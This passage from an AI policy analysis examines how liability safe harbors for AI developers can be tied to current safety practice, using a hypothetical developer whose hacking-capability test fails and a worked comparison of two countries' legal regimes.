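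## How can legal protection be tied to current practice?

Lawmakers can keep a safe harbor from rewarding outdated work by making the protection depend on current practice. The table lists eight ways to do this. Most laws would need several of them, because companies stop improving for different reasons.

| Design | Cause of lock-in it addresses | Cost in certainty | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
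| Protection that expires unless renewed | Habit, and tools built around an old method | The company can't be sure of renewal | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Reference to the current version, with a grace period | Reliance on a superseded text | The company's duties change when somebody else revises the text | The people who write the text put off revising it |
| Loss of protection once the developer knows, or should know, that a method has failed | No legal gain from doing more | High, because a court decides afterwards what the company should have known | Companies avoid bad news |
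| Reviews triggered by capabilities or incidents | A text that ages between scheduled reviews | Low, until a review changes something | Companies under-report incidents |
| Credit for alternatives at least as safe | Fear of losing protection by changing methods | The company may not know whether its evidence is enough | Companies choose a flattering comparison |
| A public list of current methods | Companies waiting for one another to switch | Low while the list is current | Lobbying over what goes on the list |
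| Auditors who judge adequacy | Checks limited to what the text mentions | Two auditors may disagree | Companies shop for a lenient auditor |
| A reward limited to lower fines or lighter supervision | No legal gain from doing more | High, because victims can still sue | Lighter supervision hides gaps |

### Protection that runs out

If Tarnbrook has to renew its protection every 12 months, it has to explain each time why its old hacking questions still work. Under a permanent certificate, it might never be asked to. But renewal becomes a formality if officials accept last year's documents with a new date. A regulator could also delay a renewal to put pressure on a company. A law can prevent that by continuing the protection while an application is pending, although a slow regulator would then prolong the protection of companies that use outdated tests.

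A certificate can also depend on conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that name the model version, safety settings and form of release they cover, and that lapse if any of these changes materially. Information security and aviation already have similar rules, but for AI there is no agreement yet on how large a change should void a certificate. The conditions would also have to cover the test, because the hacking questions can stop being a useful measure even if Tarnbrook's model doesn't change.

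A law that refers to the current version of a code needs less paperwork. Ohio's one-year grace period for moving to a new version would be too long for most AI tests. However long the grace period is, following either version should protect a company from the day the new one appears. Otherwise, a company could lose its protection by adopting the better method early.

Neither design makes anyone write a better code. If protected companies help to draft it, they can keep an easy requirement by never agreeing on a replacement. A law could give the code's clauses an end date too, so that a clause stops bringing protection if nobody has revised or reconfirmed it for, say, 18 months. That would put pressure on the drafters, but it would also punish companies that had no part in the delay.

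### When a test has failed

US courts already consider what a company knew about a risk. Fryc cites *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), in which the company knew of a remaining risk, failed to warn people or fix it, and was liable for punitive damages even though it had followed industry standards. A safe harbor could have a similar exception, so that Tarnbrook would lose its protection if it knew the hacking questions had failed and kept relying on them.

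It is difficult to choose between a standard based on what Tarnbrook knew and one based on what it should have known. If only actual knowledge counts, Tarnbrook is safest when nobody in the company reads the research. If a court can also ask what Tarnbrook should have known, it will do so after an attack, when it can easily find the one paper that predicted the problem and forget the many warnings that were mistaken.

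A clear starting point for the response period would help with both problems. For example, the law could give a company 30 days to respond after an independent group reproduces a published failure or the company finds a failure itself. A company that looked for weaknesses and dealt with them in time would then keep its legal protection.

The EU code offers another starting point. Signatories have to list in each Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. A law could end protection when one of those conditions occurs. Tarnbrook would know the conditions in advance because it wrote them, but it would also have a reason to write them narrowly, so somebody outside the company would have to check the list.

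New capabilities and incidents can also trigger a review of a code's text. Under the EU code, a signatory may have to reassess its own framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. The code has no such rule for revising its own text. If it did, the break-ins of summer 2026 could have started a review that year, before the one due in 2027.

Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. The AI Office could use these estimates to begin a review before those models exist. Companies would lose little certainty, since a review doesn't have to change anything. But a company that wanted to avoid reviews could report fewer near misses or test its models less thoroughly.

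The trigger for a review can also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* criticises thresholds based only on training compute and stresses that thresholds need updating as technology changes. A rule that started a review whenever a model passed a certain score on the hacking questions would stop being useful once those questions became outdated.

### Methods the text does not name

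The EU code already gives some credit for alternatives, but a company may still worry that its evidence won't satisfy a regulator. A law could let Tarnbrook submit a comparison of the two tests before it replaced the questions with the network trial. Its protection would then stay in force unless the regulator objected within 30 days. An overworked regulator might approve a poor method by missing the deadline, but if silence counted as refusal, a missed deadline would delay good methods. Companies should need no permission to add a test, so this procedure needs to cover only companies that drop or replace one.

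It will be hard to show that a new method is at least as safe as the existing one. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy call it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A company could also run twenty comparisons and submit only the most favourable. For audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone sees the results, and doing the same here would make the comparisons more trustworthy. Running the old and new methods side by side for a few months would be better, though more expensive.

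A public body could spare each company this work by declaring which methods are current. It could list the methods that bring protection, or only those that no longer do. A list of failed methods is less likely to freeze practice, because companies can still choose any method not on it. If the AI Office put the hacking questions on such a list, as an earlier draft of the EU code would have allowed, every developer would have to drop them at the same time.

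California plans a slower process. According to CalMatters, SB 813 requires the agency in charge of the criteria to convene working groups and report their findings to the legislature. Fathom's *independent oversight marketplace for AI* would have the government set safety goals and leave the technical criteria to independent verifiers. Officials wouldn't have to maintain a list of tests, but they would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier's criteria no longer served the goals.

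Any official list attracts lobbying. A developer that invented a test gains an advantage if the test is listed, and one that does badly on a test has a reason to want it removed.

### Auditors who can find the text inadequate

To check adherence, an auditor asks whether Tarnbrook ran the hacking questions, and to judge adequacy, the auditor also asks whether the answers are still evidence about the risk of a real attack. Under the EU code, signatories assess both the adequacy of their own frameworks and their adherence to them.

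The danger of checking only adherence is that companies will adopt the expected documents and review processes without materially changing their practices or the risk. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, calls this "symbolic compliance". The review recommends building adaptability into the structure of regulation, partly because many practitioners struggle to keep up with new model capabilities and failures.

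*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own methods and measures, so that they do more than confirm good results on a test the company chose. It also recommends that they draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. But the more freedom auditors have, the more a company gains by finding a lenient one. The paper's main remedy is a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions agree.

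Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. According to the paper, these limits would probably not work for frontier AI, where auditors have few possible clients. It calls for research into other ways of paying auditors.

Even an investigator that takes no fee may need a company's help to pay for computing. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and puts the cost of one investigation at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. At that cost, an auditor with a small budget would find it hard to test the strongest models without help, though the payment doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

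States are only beginning to build these arrangements. California's September 2026 laws include a registry for AI auditors and the framework for verification organisations (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Virginia ordered a study of such a framework in April (Fathom, 2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a Fathom-backed bill that includes a pilot programme. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license verifiers. A witness told Ohio lawmakers that a draft provision would give developers who completed the process a rebuttable presumption in court (Citizen Portal).

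A presumption based on an audit should depend on whether the auditor found the company's tests adequate. Otherwise, an audit that only confirmed Tarnbrook had run the listed tests would raise the burden of proof for the hospital that criminals attacked using Tarnbrook's model, even though the auditor never considered whether the tests worked. When an auditor finds a test inadequate, the company needs some time to replace it, or it will try hard to keep the auditor from recording the finding.

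*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may decline to audit the most dangerous systems because a company could sue them over an unfavourable report. It supports narrow legal protection for careful auditors, as long as victims can still sue at least one of the auditor and the developer. The final version of the California report similarly clarifies that the safe harbors it discusses are for outside researchers, not AI companies.

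### A smaller reward

Limiting the reward to a lower fine or fewer inspections is the easiest way to keep ordinary liability working. Tarnbrook still has to pay the hospital if it was careless, so a better test can still save it money. Drafters also have less to get right, because an outdated code does less damage when following it brings only a small benefit. However, some companies may not bother to join. Lower fines are also safer than fewer inspections, because officials who inspect members less often may take longer to notice that a test has stopped working.

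Kierans and colleagues suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But a company would have a financial reason to improve only up to the cap, because any damage beyond it would cost the company nothing more. This is a serious weakness if the main worry is a catastrophe.

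A shield can also be limited to certain kinds of harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds the case for one strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented even with best practices. A shield limited to such cases would stay tied to current practice. If the network trial was already best practice and would have led Tarnbrook to block the attack on the hospital, the shield wouldn't apply. But Tarnbrook would have to argue in every case about what it could have prevented, so this shield would give it much less certainty than one that depended on a certificate.

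### Can a law adopt a text that nobody has written yet?

American lawmakers often refer to private standards, but many rules accept only a particular edition. Under a US Department of Energy regulation reproduced by FindLaw, later amendments to the cited standards have no effect on the department's rules until the department adopts them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation By Reference* sets out a state rule that also excludes later editions. Kenosha County's ordinance *Future Revisions or Updates* instead adopts future revisions automatically unless the county acts.

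Automatic adoption raises a constitutional problem because it can amount to letting a private body write the law. The issue came up in *City of Warren v. State Construction Code Commission*, a Michigan dispute over a state building code that incorporated part of a private model code. The trial judge relied on a 1905 decision that a legislature cannot delegate its power to make law but can delegate the power to determine a fact on which the law depends.

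This distinction suggests a safer way to draft a safe harbor. The legislature could make protection depend on using a test that still gives reliable results, and let a public agency decide which tests do. The agency would be applying a rule that elected lawmakers chose. It could use a private standard as evidence without having to accept every new edition.

Laws that reward companies for following a private standard, such as Ohio's, are easier to defend than laws that punish people for breaking one, because no company has to follow the standard. But victims have no such choice, and if a standards body made its standard easier to meet, they could lose claims that would have succeeded before the change.

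Fair notice is a separate requirement. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had not told them before the broadcasts that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules. For a safe harbor, the safest course is to publish the text free of charge, allow time to comply, and apply each change only from its effective date, so that a company doesn't lose protection for what it did in March because of a notice published in May.

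The EU's practice of citing dated editions also affects standards that refer to other standards. An undated reference brings in the latest edition, including changes the Commission has never assessed, so the Commission generally expects dated references in the parts of a harmonised standard that support legal requirements. Starting with *Meroni* in 1958, the Court of Justice has also limited how far EU institutions can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies.

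Whether a standard binds someone can also depend on whether it has been published. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20), a 2022 case about measuring cigarette emissions, the Court held that international standards the EU had not published could bind companies with access to them, but not the general public.

The EU code is not a harmonised standard, so these rules on dated references don't stop the AI Office from explaining what "state of the art" means today. But a fine based on a new interpretation would be vulnerable to legal challenge if the company could not have foreseen that interpretation. Where tests change quickly, the AI Office therefore has good reason to publish its view before it penalises anyone.

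### Easy revision also makes weakening easy

A law that adopts every new version of a text also adopts the bad ones. If the drafters removed the network trial to save companies money, Tarnbrook could stop running the trial and keep its legal protection. A text can be weakened even without a fast procedure, as the EU code's clause on safety mitigations was during drafting.

Publishing the reasons for a change makes it harder to revise the protected text quietly. Under the EU code, a signatory that updates its framework must explain how and why in a changelog. A law could require the same from the public or private body that revises the protected text, along with the evidence it relied on and the names of those who asked for the change. Fryc describes two Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, that would require any later amendments or rules to take outside standards into account. That is a weaker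 safeguard, because officials can consider a standard and then ignore it.

An even stricter rule would require anyone who wants to weaken or remove a requirement to show that the change doesn't increase risk. New requirements could take effect quickly, while reductions would need a longer consultation and approval by a public body. Emergency powers should only allow the rules to be made stricter, because a government could otherwise use them to help a favoured company release a model.

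Drafters would have to define "reduction" carefully. When NIST stopped recommending regular password changes, it removed a requirement and improved its advice. A rule that banned deletions would have preserved the bad advice and created the lock-in that easy revision is supposed to prevent. Drafters should therefore define a reduction by comparing the risk before and after a change, and should allow an old test to be removed when evidence shows it no longer works and a better one replaces it.

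### A worked example: the test fails in month four

The dates and amounts in this example are illustrative. Suppose Tarnbrook sells its model in two countries. Both give developers immunity from lawsuits over misuse if they were meeting a named code when the attack happened. Both codes accept the hacking questions, and Tarnbrook's protection begins on 1 January 2027 in both countries.

The first country, Norland, ties legal protection to a text that can be revised. Protection lasts 12 months, companies have 90 days to adopt a revised text, and the regulator can issue an emergency notice that takes effect after 14 days. The other country, Sudland, has fixed its text for two years.

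On 10 April, two research groups report that models with low scores on the hacking questions can break into a realistic copy of a company network. Norland's regulator spends three weeks checking the finding and publishes an emergency notice on 1 May. From 15 May, testing with the questions alone no longer earns legal protection.

Tarnbrook can't do a proper network trial in two weeks, about half the time the EU code suggests for most evaluations. So the notice has to require something Tarnbrook can do immediately, such as letting only vetted customers use the model's hacking abilities. Tarnbrook does this by 15 May, keeps its protection and starts the trial.

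On 1 July, Norland publishes a revised code that requires the trial or a method at least as good. The 90 days end on 29 September. On 1 January 2028, Tarnbrook has to renew, and the regulator looks at its trial results and any newer research. In Sudland, Tarnbrook can rely on the questions until 1 January 2029.

Each of Norland's rules would eventually end protection for the failed test, but at very different times.

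| What ends protection for the failed test | Date | Days after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Norland's emergency notice | 15 May 2027 | 35 |
| Norland's revised text, after the grace period | 29 September 2027 | 172 |
| The end of Norland's 12-month period | 1 January 2028 | 266 |
| The end of Sudland's two-year text | 1 January 2029 | 632 |

#### What it means for Tarnbrook's costs

Suppose that Tarnbrook would always have to pay for an attack if it had no immunity, and that the earlier figures apply in each country. An attack would cause €2 billion of harm, and spending €10 million a year on the trial and the fixes that follow it would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%.

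In Sudland, immunity again means that the trial brings Tarnbrook no legal benefit. In Norland, if Tarnbrook ignored the notice and relied on the questions, it would face expected damages of €40 million a year, so spending €10 million on the trial to remove that exposure is clearly worthwhile. If Tarnbrook decides separately for each country and skips the trial in Sudland for all 632 days, it saves about €17 million there and adds about €35 million of expected harm.

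The gap would be much smaller if the reward were only a lower fine. The hospital could then sue in Sudland as well, and Tarnbrook would have a reason to run the trial in both countries.

#### Gaps in the design

The victim of an attack on 1 May would have no claim in either country, even though Tarnbrook could have read the research three weeks earlier. Norland could close this gap by ending protection as soon as a developer should have known of the failure, but Tarnbrook would then lose the certainty that the 14-day notice provides. A reasonable compromise is to use the notice for published research and a knowledge rule for failures that Tarnbrook discovers itself, since the regulator can't issue a notice about a failure it hasn't heard of.

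The research might also be wrong. Tarnbrook would then have restricted its model and lost customers for nothing. To limit the damage, Norland could make emergency notices lapse after 90 days unless the regulator confirms them.

That would leave a 47-day gap in this example. The notice would lapse on 13 August, but the revised text wouldn't become compulsory until 29 September, and in between the hacking questions would bring full protection again. The law should keep a confirmed notice in force until the revised text becomes compulsory.

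The date used to judge compliance also matters. If immunity depended on the code in force when Tarnbrook released its model, the notice would not affect the model already on sale. Norland instead applies the code in force at the time of the attack, so Tarnbrook has to keep testing old models or withdraw them. This is expensive for a company that supports many versions, but criminals can use an old model as easily as a new one.

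### Stable rules and moving tests

Stable rules help developers plan. A notice requiring a test just before a launch could cost a developer far more than the test itself, and small companies may not have the staff to respond to new rules every few months. A regulator can also misuse the power to change rules quickly.

Ball points to the American insurance crisis of the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment, among others, unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. The comparison supports predictable rules but not fixed tests. Those companies couldn't tell what courts would make them pay for, whereas Tarnbrook in Norland knows the process for changing the tests and how long it will have to respond.

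The safety argument for updating rules is that a test that no longer works gives false reassurance, and a law that rewards its use prolongs the problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, that policymakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait. The report favours letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. This leaves room for better methods, provided the verifiers can tell when a method has stopped working.

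The two sides can agree on quite a lot. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends setting lasting goals while letting practices change, and checking each thing at a pace that matches how fast it changes, perhaps once a year for governance, after each release or incident for major decisions, and continuously for a model's behaviour in use. A law could likewise keep its duties, notice periods and rules of evidence the same for years while the accepted tests changed. Companies could then plan for change even though they couldn't predict the next test.

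When a test fails suddenly, a developer wants time to confirm the problem and replace the method, but every extra week leaves the public relying on a test that doesn't work. Norland set the period at 14 days. A longer period would suit Tarnbrook better and a shorter one would suit the hospital, and no drafting can remove that conflict.
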